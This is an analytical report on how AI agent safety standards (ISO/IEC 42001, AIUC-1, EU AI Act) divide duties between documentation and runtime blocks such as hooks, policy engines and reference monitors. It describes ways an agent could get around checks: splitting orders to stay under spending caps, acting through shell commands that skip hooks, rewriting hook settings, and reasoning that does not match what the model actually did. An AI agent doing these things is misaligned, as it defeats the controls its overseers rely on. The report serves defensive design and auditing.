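# Runtime enforcement and documentation in AI safety standards

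## What written controls and runtime blocks each do

Runtime enforcement checks each action a computer system proposes while it runs, and allows, refuses, changes or holds the action before it takes effect. Documentation means the policies, assessments, assigned roles and records an organisation uses to show how it manages a system. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) use both, and the difference matters most for AI agents, which are AI models that choose and carry out a series of actions using tools such as databases, browsers or payment systems. A person decides whether to follow a chatbot's bad advice, but a purchasing agent's bad order goes straight to the supplier.

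The model in an agent uses a tool by producing a tool call, a structured request to do something such as create a purchase order for a given vendor and amount. Ordinary software around the model reads the request and carries it out. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used specification for connecting models to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them automatically based on the context and the user's prompts. Runtime enforcement happens between the request and its execution.

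The texts that set safety expectations for agents differ in legal form. A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs itself, including who is responsible and how staff assess and review risks. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international management-system standard for AI, and companies can be certified against it. A technical standard fixes properties of a product or an interface, such as the format of a message. Laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, bind everyone within their scope. Voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), becomes binding only if a contract or a regulator adopts it. A text's legal form does not determine what each clause requires of the software. A law can call for a report, and voluntary guidance can call for a hard stop, so it is more useful to compare individual requirements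 than whole texts.

### Four kinds of requirement

An organisation meets a documentary requirement with a policy, procedure, assessment, assigned role or record. For an AI purchasing agent, that might be a written procurement policy with a named owner. To meet a testing requirement, the organisation must show how the agent behaved in trials, for example on several hundred simulated orders that included some forged invoices. Under a monitoring requirement, it logs or watches the agent's behaviour, but the log does not itself stop any action. A blocking requirement calls for a mechanism that can stop an action before it takes effect, regardless of the model's output.

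In doubtful cases, a requirement counts as blocking only if its mechanism can stop the action without the model's cooperation. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency*, published in January 2026, matches six common proposals for overseeing agents (logging, kill switches, sandboxing, rate limits, human approval and transparency) to the principles they serve. By the test above, logging is monitoring, and transparency requirements are mostly documentary. A sandbox, which confines the agent to an isolated environment, is a block, and so is a rate limit. A kill switch blocks only what the agent would have done after someone pressed it, not the action that caused the alarm.

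Claude Code, a programming agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, uses both written instructions and permission rules. Developers can write standing instructions in a file that the model reads at the start of every session. Anthropic, which makes the agent, calls these instructions "context, not enforced configuration" in its documentation and adds that Claude follows them more consistently when they are specific and concise. An instruction never to delete files therefore makes deletion less likely but does not block it, however emphatic the wording. Permission rules are applied by the surrounding program, and Anthropic explains that nothing in the prompt changes what that program allows.

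Whether a runtime control can prevent an action also depends on when it runs. Claude Code lets users attach hooks, small programs that run at fixed points in the agent's work. Anthropic gives an example of two hooks that both run just before a shell command. One copies every command to a log file, and the other refuses any command containing "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it. When the model issues such a command, the first hook logs it and the second blocks it. With only the first hook, the command would be logged and the folder deleted. Hooks that run after a tool has finished cannot undo what it did.

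Human approval needs the same scrutiny. The Model Context Protocol states that there "SHOULD" always be a person able to deny tool calls. In technical specifications, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation and "MUST" marks an obligation. The protocol reserves "MUST" for such things as the metadata fields in every request. An approval step is a block only if execution waits for the answer. An email telling a manager about an order already sent is monitoring. Even a step that does wait can become a formality. Claude Code users can install a hook that answers permission prompts for them, and Anthropic warns that a hook with an empty filter would approve every prompt, including file writes and shell commands.

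A runtime block need not follow fixed rules. Claude Code also supports hooks that ask a second AI model whether to allow an action, and that model returns yes or no. Such a hook is still a block, because the model that proposed the action doesn't decide whether it goes ahead. But it is not a deterministic control, which follows fixed rules and so gives the same decision for the same inputs. A standard meant to make refusals predictable therefore has to specify determinism as well as blocking. Some designs combine fixed rules with a model's judgment. In *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system for protecting programming agents, a fixed profile settles the common requests and an AI model judges whether the rest are necessary and safe.

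### The reference monitor

The idea of a compulsory check between a program and everything it can access dates from the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it commissioned a panel to find out how. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), treated as the central problem a malicious user who has legitimate access and writes programs to seize control of the machine. Barriers around the computer don't stop such a user. The report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The list is a matrix with users and programs in the rows, the things they might access in the columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

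Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can switch off the protection. It must always be invoked. Any programs that may skip the check become part of the security apparatus and must satisfy the other conditions themselves. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and a certifier has no basis for certifying it.

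The report tested these conditions on a computer of the time, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call on the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

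Much like Anderson's user, an AI agent has legitimate access, but its owner cannot rely on its intentions because text in a web page or an invoice may redirect it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) adapts the monitor to tool calls. The monitor tracks the current state *s*, such as the amount spent this month. When the agent proposes a call *t*, the monitor suspends it and computes the state that would follow, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*). If the policy forbids *s′*, the monitor blocks the call, keeps *s* and returns the reason to the agent, which can try something else. Otherwise the tool runs and *s′* becomes the new state.

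The three conditions are harder to meet than the procedure suggests. Constant invocation, for example, fails when a Claude Code hook is attached only to the file-editing tools, because the hook does not run when the model changes a file through a shell command, as Anthropic's documentation notes. *Kairos* (2026) argues more generally that monitors at the level of tool calls cover only the actions an agent declares, and it instead places its monitor at the boundary through which all input and output must pass. *AgentBouncer* intercepts system calls, the requests that running programs make to the operating system, so it also checks operations hidden inside a harmless-looking script.

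Hooks may also be vulnerable to tampering. According to Anthropic, a user can ask Claude to rewrite the hook settings, so the model may be able to change the file that holds the rules unless something else protects it. Organisations can put hooks in managed settings, where the off-switch in a user's own settings does not disable them. Small errors in the hook script can also let actions through. A hook blocks an action by exiting with code 2, but if the script fails with any other error code, the action goes ahead and a notice appears in the transcript. A developer who has not read this in the manual may believe that a crash stops the agent.

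*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) specifies what an agent must present before a high-risk action may proceed. It explicitly assumes that, in deployment, checking is constant, the checker is protected, and there is no other route to the same effect. An auditor who certifies only the checking software has therefore not established that a particular company's agent is under its control, because someone still has to look for other routes.

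### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Suppose that a monitor meets all three conditions. There are still goals it cannot secure, and in 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out a mathematical limit. His monitors watch a program's steps as they come and halt the program if the next step would break the policy. They have no knowledge of the future, or of what the program might have done instead. Write P(σ) for "run σ complies with the policy". Schneider showed that any policy such a monitor can enforce has three features:

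- The policy judges each run by itself. The system complies if P(σ) holds for every run σ, with no comparison between runs.
- A bad beginning cannot be repaired. If P fails for some finite beginning τ, it fails for every continuation of τ. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation through in the hope that later steps will put it right.
- Every violation shows up in finite time. If P fails for a run, it already fails for some finite beginning of that run.

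Computer scientists call a policy with these features a safety property, which has the form "this never happens". Schneider's example forbids sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. In the first, everything is permitted, and reading a file moves the monitor to the second. In the second, an attempt to send halts the program. The guarantee holds only if the definition of "send" covers every way the system can send a message, and Schneider warns that there may be many, some of them deep inside the system.

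A runtime monitor cannot guarantee that a required action eventually happens. In Schneider's example, once a customer has paid for a service, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver it. The monitor cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting. Similarly, a monitor can ensure that a purchasing agent never pays an unapproved vendor, but not that it pays every approved invoice. An agent that does nothing complies with every rule that only forbids actions. Duties to report an incident or give a customer an explanation therefore need people, procedures or software that performs the duty.

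A deadline such as "deliver within three days" counts as a safety property because it has a definite moment of failure, but a monitor still cannot enforce it, because halting the program does not stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this precise by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure, since it can refuse the login. It cannot enforce a requirement that every request receive its delivery within three time units, since it can only observe time passing. The wording of a standard therefore affects whether a monitor can enforce it. A monitor can enforce "no flagged action shall proceed until a person has reviewed it", but not "a person shall review each flagged action within 24 hours".

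A single run cannot show whether confidential data influenced a message, because that depends on what the message would have been if the data had been different. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking every message after the system reads the data, but this also blocks harmless messages.

Schneider's limit applies to monitors that can only watch and halt. A monitor that can also hold an effect and release it later can enforce strictly more policies. *Kairos* builds on this by keeping proposed effects in a staging area and checking them at release. It delays the check because whether an action is authorised often depends on where the data came from and what the user intended, and a monitor that must allow or block an action immediately will either refuse legitimate work or let attacks through. The monitor must notify the agent when it refuses a held effect, or the agent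 will carry on as if the effect had taken place.

### Deciding which goals belong at runtime

The theory rules out some goals, but an organisation still needs a way to decide which of its obligations to turn into runtime blocks. Koch (2026) proposes one in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*. He observes that the main ISO and NIST frameworks set objectives without defining a policy language or a format for actions, so an organisation can satisfy them without any meaningful runtime control over its agent. He also rejects the idea that one could translate an entire standard into machine rules.

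The method has five steps. A reviewer rewrites an objective from a standard or company policy as a precise control with seven parts: the actor, the type of action, what the action affects, the precondition, the decision, the evidence recorded and the owner. For example, "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" becomes a control with the purchasing agent as the actor, creating an order as the action, the vendor's record as what it affects, the vendor being on the approved list as the precondition, allow or deny as the decision, a signed record of that decision as the evidence, and the procurement department as the owner.

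The third step scores the control against a rubric. A goal suits runtime enforcement when

- the harm must be prevented before the action executes;
- the software can observe the relevant facts beforehand;
- someone can write the policy as a crisp rule;
- the decision needs little social or ethical judgment;
- mistakes are hard to reverse;
- the outcome leaves clear evidence.

The reviewer then assigns the control to one or more layers (governance, design, runtime and later assurance). Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default. Finally, the reviewer names the evidence and the owner. Koch applies these steps to an imaginary purchasing agent that searches catalogues, compares quotes and drafts orders.

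| Requirement | Suitability for runtime, per Koch | Where the control mainly sits |
|---|---|---|
| Orders go only to approved vendors | High | Restricted vendor directory; check of the vendor's ID before the order |
| A person approves purchases above EUR 5,000 | High | Approval gate at runtime |
| The agent reaches only the systems that it needs | High to medium | Limited credentials; authorisation of each tool |
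| Supplier ranking is fair, explainable and open to challenge | Low | Design of the ranking; audits; human review of exceptions |
| Every change is attributable and replayable | Medium to high | Logging at runtime; storage and replay afterwards |

The vendor rule is easy to enforce at runtime because the tool call contains the vendor's identity and the approved list already exists. A policy engine, which is software outside the model that applies written rules to each tool call, can compare the two before the order goes out. The spending rule works the same way because the call also contains the amount, and the gate holds the order until an approval arrives. Koch stresses that the EUR 5,000 threshold is illustrative and does not come from any standard.

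Even crisp rules need careful drafting. An agent that splits a EUR 9,000 purchase into two orders of EUR 4,500 passes a check that examines each order alone. The rule has to cover the running total, so one of Koch's criteria for judging a control is whether it can take account of accumulated state. He also notes that blocks work best on an agent whose designers have already limited its tools and credentials. Such an agent has fewer ways to place an order, so the blocks have fewer to cover.

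Fair ranking fails the rubric at several points. Reasonable buyers disagree about how to weigh price against delivery time, or whether a new supplier deserves a chance, and no field in a tool call contains the answer. Unfairness may also be visible only when someone compares many rankings or asks how a supplier would have fared under another name, the same difficulty Schneider found with secrecy. A company could instead require that no vendor receive more than 40 per cent of orders, and a policy engine would enforce that perfectly, but it would be a different requirement. Koch's first criterion for evaluating a translated control is whether it preserves the original meaning or narrows it into "a misleading heuristic".

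Koch's method is a proposal that has not been empirically validated. He worked from public summaries of the ISO standards rather than their individual clauses. He also leaves trials on real agents to future work, so there is no evidence yet that two reviewers would score the same goal alike. The parts of the rubric on advance observability and a determinate rule follow closely from the theory of what monitors can do, but how much judgment is too much remains a matter of opinion.

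### Testing and proof

A block is only as trustworthy as the software that performs it. The two main ways to gain confidence in that software are testing and formal verification. Testing means running the software on chosen inputs and examining the results. Formal verification means proving mathematically, with the proof checked by machine where possible, that a component meets a precisely stated property in every case the proof's assumptions cover.

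Anderson explained the weakness of testing with the "tiger teams" that the military hired to break into its computers. If a team succeeds, it has found a flaw, but others may remain after the fix. If it fails, the system's security is still unknown, because the result depends so heavily on the team's skill. No known team had failed by 1972. The report recommended basing certification on a proof that the design was secure and a demonstration that the finished system matched the design.

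Proof also differs from runtime enforcement because it covers every run a program could produce, whereas a monitor follows one run as it unfolds. Schneider observes that a policy needs no runtime check if an engineer can prove in advance that the program never violates it. In an agent, the checker is the natural first candidate for proof because it can be small and follow fixed rules. For the vendor rule, the property to prove might be that, for every possible tool call that creates an order, the checker returns "allow" only if the vendor is on the approved list. Testing ten thousand orders would support that claim only for those orders, whereas a proof would establish it for every possible order, including malformed ones that no tester thought to try.

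A proof about the checker assumes that the approved list is correct, that the hardware works and that every order passes through the checker. It also needs an exact statement of what to prove, and the procurement policy's wording, "fair" supplier ranking, is too vague for that.

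## Two standards a company can be certified against: ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

A company that wants outside confirmation that it controls its AI agents can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the organisation, or AIUC-1, which covers a particular agent and the software around it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed US start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. For the purchasing agent, the practical difference is whether anyone outside the company checks that the software would stop a bad order.

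### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. ISO presents it as a way to manage AI-related risks and opportunities across an organisation, not as an examination of specific AI applications. ISO sells the text, so most public information about it comes from ISO's own summary, standards catalogues, and firms that audit or advise companies. These sources broadly agree on the standard's structure and on how an audit runs, but they seldom reproduce the wording of individual controls. Claims about the standard's structure are therefore better supported than claims that it never requires a particular mechanism.

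The main body of ISO/IEC 42001 consists of clauses that every certified organisation must follow. According to *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the organisation begins with its context, working out who has an interest in its AI systems, whether it provides, produces or only uses them, and what the management system will cover. Clauses on leadership and planning follow. *Information technology*, a catalogue entry from iTeh Standards, lists the rest: support (resources, competence and documents), operation, performance evaluation (monitoring, internal audit and management review) and improvement. Together, the clauses form a cycle in which the organisation plans its controls, operates them, checks the results and corrects problems.

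The planning clause largely determines whether the company ends up with a runtime block. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* quotes clause 6.1.3, under which an organisation must "determine all controls that are necessary" to treat its risks in the way it has chosen. The organisation then checks its controls against Annex A, a reference list of controls at the back of the standard, to make sure it has not left out a necessary one.

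Accounts differ on how binding Annex A is. *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025), an article by a manager at the audit firm Schellman, says that the annex has 38 controls under nine objectives and that certification requires compliance with them. The Cloud Security Alliance calls the annex a reference set, from which an organisation selects the controls that apply and justifies any exclusions in a statement of applicability. This reading fits the quoted wording of clause 6.1.3 better. The Alliance adds that most controls apply to most organisations in practice, and that auditors use the statement as their main guide to what a company has put in place.

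If the company with the purchasing agent lists fraudulent suppliers as a risk, it might treat the risk with a software check, a buyer's review or both. The auditor then examines whether the choice is reasonable and whether the company carries it out.

The audit has two stages. In the first, which Sigman puts at one or two days, the auditor reads the policies and other documents and judges whether the management system's design is ready for a full audit. In the second, which takes about one to three weeks depending on scope, the auditor interviews staff, watches processes and collects evidence that the controls operate as described. As Sigman describes them, neither stage includes an attempt to make the AI system misbehave. The certificate lasts three years. In the second and third years the auditor does a shorter review of the later clauses and a sample of the Annex A controls, and a full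 audit follows in the fourth.

Before a certification body can issue accredited certificates, an accreditation body must review its methods and the competence of its teams and watch it carry out an audit. The accreditation body repeats these checks every year.

### What a management system secures, and what it permits

A runtime block depends on people in the organisation who know that the purchasing agent exists, decide what it may buy and answer for the result. The company also needs a complete list of its agents to monitor them all. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents*, an opinion article, argues that ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk framework already provide the structure for this. It says that applying them to agents means giving each agent an owner, a stated purpose, limited access and a planned end. The company registers new agents, reviews them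 periodically and retires those whose access nobody can justify.

The general wording also keeps the standard applicable as technology changes. Its scope, as iTeh Standards reproduces it, covers any organisation that provides or uses AI products or services, whatever its size. A duty to assess risks and choose controls applies to a company with a chatbot and to one whose agent places orders, whereas a 2023 standard that specified how to filter a chatbot's replies would be of little use to the second company.

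A management system can also handle questions that no policy engine can settle. Fair supplier ranking, which scored low on Koch's rubric, still needs somebody to assess its effects, hear complaints and change the criteria. Even the clear-cut rule about approved vendors depends on such work. If an approved supplier turns out to be a front for fraud, the policy engine will keep approving orders to it until somebody removes it from the list.

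But a company can have all of this and still have no effective way to block its agent's actions. For example, the purchasing agent might send each order immediately and email a manager, who must review it within a day. The company has a written procedure, a trained manager and complete review records. The Cloud Security Alliance says that when a company relies mainly on human oversight, an auditor will first request documented review procedures, escalation paths and records of overrides. This company can produce them all, even though a fraudulent order reaches the supplier before the manager opens the email.

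The standard's requirement for "all controls that are necessary" can lead to a runtime block. If the company's own risk assessment concludes that an order to an unapproved vendor must never be sent, a review the next day does not treat the risk, and a competent auditor should object. Whether the standard leads to a block depends on the company's view of the risk and the auditor's understanding of the software, and a customer cannot tell the outcome from the certificate. A customer who obtains the statement of applicability and the risk assessment behind it can find out more. Help Net Security calls applying the frameworks "the hard part" and suggests using identity and access systems to do it.

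### What AIUC-1 contains

AIUC publishes the requirements of AIUC-1. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reproduces the release of 15 July 2026. AIUC wrote the document that month in response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The release has 51 active requirements in six domains: data and privacy (8), security (10), safety (12), reliability (4), accountability (15) and society (2), which concerns misuse for cyberattacks or weapons. It also lists the numbers of two former requirements that AIUC merged into others early in 2026.

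Each requirement is about a sentence long, with more specific controls beneath it labelled "shoulds" and "mays". AIUC describes one of the mays, human approval of sensitive tool calls, as a supplemental control that a company can select. In its response, AIUC also treats five whole requirements as optional: flagging risky outputs for human review, monitoring across risk categories, real-time feedback and intervention, a quality-management system, and documentation for transparency. The controls for intervention include ways for users to pause, stop or redirect the agent, so an agent might earn a certificate without giving its users a way to stop it. However, the company's plans for security breaches and harmful outputs should cover immediate measures such as freezing the system.

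AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The first-quarter 2026 update changed 26 requirements and labelled the evidence as legal, technical, operational or third-party, according to *AIUC-1*, an unsigned reference page about the standard. The labels help a company decide whether its lawyers, engineers, managers or an outside firm should supply each item. They do not distinguish blocking controls from other controls, since log settings and block settings are both technical evidence. AIUC lists the evidence items, and whether each is mandatory or supplemental, in an online registry separate from the text of the requirements.

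The table sorts all 51 requirements by what their short statements call for, though a few could reasonably go in a different row.

| What the statement calls for | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A policy, plan, record, review or assigned role | 15 | Failure plan for security breaches |
| Tests | 7 | Third-party testing of tool calls |
| Detection, alerts, monitoring or logs | 5 | Logs of the agent's activity |
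| Notices to users, or ways for them to intervene | 2 | Disclosure that the user is dealing with AI |
| Safeguards that prevent or limit something | 22 | Restriction of unsafe tool calls |

In the largest group, the controls for several requirements call for much less than the blocking those requirements seem to describe. For protecting trade secrets, the only "should" is guidance telling users what not to enter. To prevent copyright breaches, a company should document the protections its model provider offers, such as an indemnity clause. For preventing catastrophic misuse, the "should" is a set of test results from the model's developer. In all three cases, software to detect or filter the material is a "may". In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society domains,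 where documentation alone can sometimes satisfy a requirement.

### Tool calls, identities and code

The requirement closest to runtime enforcement is D003, "Restrict unsafe tool calls". It requires safeguards or technical controls that prevent tool calls from executing unauthorised actions, reaching restricted information or making decisions beyond their intended scope. Three controls are "shoulds":

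- The company validates and authorises tool calls, for example by allowing only approved functions and checking the parameters before execution.
- It enforces rate limits and transaction caps on what the agent does autonomously.
- It monitors and logs execution, including attempts at unauthorised access.

Checking parameters before execution and capping transactions both stop an action before it happens, so a company that only emails a manager afterward would have trouble showing that it meets D003. This is a real improvement on a standard that leaves the choice of control to the company. However, D003 does not address Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor. It does not require that every purchase pass through the check, or that the agent be unable to alter the check. It also does not specify what happens to an order if the check crashes. The check does not have to follow fixed rules,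 so a company could propose using a second AI model to judge each call.

A separate requirement, B006, deals with agents that exceed their authority. The company should restrict the agent to approved services and raise an alert when it tries to go beyond them. The "mays" include sandboxes, monitoring of tool definitions for changes after approval, and "pre-execution authorization hooks" that compare each tool call with a policy before it proceeds. The clearest description of a policy engine in AIUC-1 is therefore part of an optional control. A company can probably satisfy the "shoulds" of both requirements with simpler means, such as a short list of permitted tools and a spending cap built into the ordering system. That may be enough for a purchasing agent with one way to order, but an agent with a browser and a command line has many more ways to place an order.

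The 2026 text also includes optional ("may") controls on agent identity, under the requirement to limit agents' access to data. A company may give each agent a cryptographically verifiable identity and publish a card listing its tools and permissions. It may also grant permissions for a single subtask and prevent an agent from silently inheriting the permissions of the agent that launched it. Suppose a finance agent with authority to make payments starts a purchasing agent to compare quotes. If the purchasing agent inherits the payment credentials, a forged invoice that deceives it can lead to a payment, not just a bad recommendation. If both agents use one service account, no one can tell from the log which of them acted, and a policy engine cannot apply different rules to each.

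Two requirements, A008 and B010, address agents that write code. They are the last in the data and privacy domain and the security domain, respectively. An earlier count by the software vendor Aguardic gave 49 requirements, with seven under data and privacy and nine under security, and the July release has one more in each of these domains. A008 covers passwords, access keys and other secrets. The company should detect them in what users type, keep them out of generated code, and securely store those the agent needs, for instance by fetching a key only when a tool runs so that it does not stay in the text the model reads. B010 promotes safe patterns in the code itself, such as using standard login libraries and checking that a suggested software package exists. These measures improve what a coding agent produces but do not stop it from deleting a folder, which would fall under the general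 rules on tool calls and unauthorised actions.

### The purchasing agent under both audits

If the company seeks both certificates for the purchasing agent, it hires an accredited certification body for ISO/IEC 42001. That audit covers the agent as one of several AI systems. For AIUC-1, the company defines the particular agent it wants certified. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1*, describes four steps that usually take four to eight weeks. AIUC identifies gaps, helps the company close them and runs technical tests on the agent, and then an outside firm accredited by AIUC audits the evidence. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate. According to *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI, a certification company with three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001, assesses governance, policies, processes and operational controls for AIUC-1. The adversarial tests are the other part of the scheme.

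AIUC's response uses a similar example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The evidence consists of the configuration that validates tool calls, the transaction limits, the records of calls, and any approval step the company has selected. A tester then attempts unauthorised actions, access to restricted data, and decisions outside the agent's scope. The two audits would look roughly like this if applied to the procurement rules.

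| Procurement rule | What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would ask for | What AIUC-1 auditors and testers would ask for or try |
|---|---|---|
| Orders go only to approved vendors | The risk assessment, the chosen control and its owner; records of how staff maintain the vendor list | Settings that check the vendor before execution; attempts to order from an unlisted vendor |
| A person approves purchases above EUR 5,000 | The approval procedure; names of approvers; records of decisions and overrides | Transaction caps; the approval gate, if selected; attempts to exceed the cap |
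| The agent reaches only the systems it needs | The access policy and evidence of reviews | Limits on data and services; attempts to reach restricted records |
| Supplier ranking is fair and open to challenge | The impact assessment; the complaints route; the person responsible | Tests for biased output, which might not include the ranking of suppliers |
| Every change is attributable and replayable | Logging procedures and samples of the records | Activity logs; full records of tool calls and tamper-evident storage only if selected |

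In the vendor row, the ISO auditor could accept a review by a buyer as the company's chosen control, while the AIUC-1 auditor would look for a check before execution. ISO/IEC 42001 is more useful for fair ranking because AIUC-1 treats bias mainly as a defect in the text an agent produces, and a ranking can disadvantage new suppliers without containing any offensive text.

Whether the spending rule works depends heavily on details that neither standard specifies. If the agent splits a large purchase to stay under a cap on single orders, the ISO auditor still sees an approval procedure and properly completed forms for the orders that reached a manager, and the AIUC-1 auditor still sees a transaction cap. The problem is found only if someone checks the running total or a tester tries splitting an order.

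The examiners also need reliable records of what happened. AIUC argues that a model's displayed reasoning should not be treated as authoritative, because it may not reflect the steps the model used. The response recommends recording inputs and outputs, tool calls with their parameters and results, the permissions used, human approvals, and any policy gate decisions. An auditor who finds an order of EUR 7,000 can then look for an approval with an earlier time stamp, rather than rely on the model's explanation that it "confirmed the purchase with the manager".

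Sigman considers the two standards complementary, because ISO/IEC 42001 provides the foundation for the organisation and AIUC-1 examines one agent more closely. Zeltser similarly advises buyers to check whether a vendor with an AIUC-1 certificate also holds ISO/IEC 42001. Zeltser's advice deserves more weight than Sigman's view, since Sigman's employer audits companies for AIUC-1.

### What adversarial tests can establish

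AIUC-1 requires both adversarial testing and outside testing of tool calls at least every three months. Testers try to plant instructions in the material the agent reads, get the model to ignore its restrictions, and simulate malicious tool calls. A successful attack is strong evidence because it shows that a particular harmful action is possible in the system as the company has set it up. Testing can also expose faults outside the checking software. For example, if the vendor check works perfectly but the agent can place an order through a supplier's website, a tester may find that route, while a proof about the check would not reveal it.

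A failed attack is much weaker evidence. Suppose an attack on the agent succeeds with probability *p* each time, independently of earlier attempts. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300 this is about 0.05, so a success rate of 1 per cent is still just about plausible after 300 failures. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

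The real position can be worse, because attackers look for a method that nobody has tried rather than drawing at random from the tester's list. This is Anderson's objection to the tiger teams, and testing every quarter does not remove it. Testers also need to repeat trials of the parts that depend on a model's judgment, because a model that rejected a forged invoice in one run may act on it in the next. A deterministic check that rejects an order once will reject the identical order again, so testers gain more from varying the inputs to fixed rules.

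The text of AIUC-1 also doesn't set a failure rate above which an agent must lose its certificate. It requires the company to document the results and its corrective actions, so someone must still judge how severe a finding is and whether the repair is adequate. AIUC's response lists acceptance criteria among the evidence that a report on the refund agent should record, so a buyer can at least see the threshold used.

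A test result also becomes outdated when the system changes. AIUC proposes that financial firms reassess an agent after a material change, such as a new model, tool, credential, approval threshold or data source. A purchasing agent could undergo several such changes in the three months between tests. Because the certificate reflects only the annual audit, Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He also says that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit. A vendor might have the purchasing agent certified with a read-only catalogue and then sell it with a connection to the payment system.

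### The owner that tests, certifies and insures

AIUC has an unusually large role in its own scheme, as it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. It also sells insurance for AI agents, which companies can get through certification. According to Zeltser, Zack Korman argues that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. A stricter standard might reduce the number of certificates, and a firm that has helped a client fix problems has a reason to conclude that they are fixed when it runs the tests.

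Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the ratings were often too generous. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them the opposite incentive, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. This reply is somewhat persuasive because the rating agencies had no comparable stake in the securities they rated.

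The incentive is strong only if AIUC, rather than other insurers, bears a substantial share of the losses. There is no incentive if a company buys the certificate without the insurance, or if the policy excludes the harm. An insurer also cares about the losses it must pay for, which may differ from the harm an agent does. For example, if the purchasing agent unfairly rejects a small supplier, the supplier may lose business without anyone making a claim. Fees also come in immediately, while a rare and expensive failure may take years to appear.

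ISO/IEC 42001 auditors also face commercial pressure, because the company chooses and pays its certification body. But separate organisations write the standard, accredit the auditors and issue the certificates, so a lenient auditor risks having its accreditation withdrawn by a body that did not sell the audit. Under AIUC-1, an accredited auditor provides a second view of the controls, but AIUC accredits that auditor.

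AIUC discloses its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and recommends that firms be free to use an equivalent method of assurance. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If hundreds of companies pass the same set of attacks, they may all share a weakness that the set doesn't test. Publishing the test methods, the failure rates and AIUC's share of insured losses would let outsiders judge the founders' reply.

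## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act binds everyone within its scope. Its most demanding rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act calls an organisation that uses the system a deployer. For example, a software firm that sells its own agent for screening job applicants is a provider, and an employer that buys and uses the agent is a deployer.

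These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for hiring systems, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The main reasons given in the preamble are delays in producing the technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the Act. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission had proposed linking the delay to readiness, but the final text has fixed dates. The duties will therefore start even if the standards are still missing.

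The duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. A screening agent first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale unchanged without meeting them, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Whether an agent remains exempt depends largely on whether a new model or an extra tool counts as a significant change.

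### Risk management, documents and logs

The table groups the duties by kind of requirement. Some duties specify only a result, so they fit none of the four kinds until the provider chooses how to achieve it.

| Duty | Kind of requirement | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9: run a risk management process | Documentary | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Article 9: reduce risks by design and controls | Result only; may lead to a block | The mechanism |
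| Article 9: test before sale | Testing | The metrics and thresholds |
| Article 11: technical documentation | Documentary | Little, since Annex IV sets the minimum contents |
| Article 12: automatic logs | Monitoring | Which events to record |
| Article 14: let people monitor and override the system | Monitoring; possibly blocking | Whether actions wait for a person |
| Article 14: let people stop the system | Blocking, for later actions only | The procedure and the safe state |
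| Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Result only; tests can supply evidence | The appropriate level and the mechanism |
| Article 17: quality management | Documentary | The detailed procedures |

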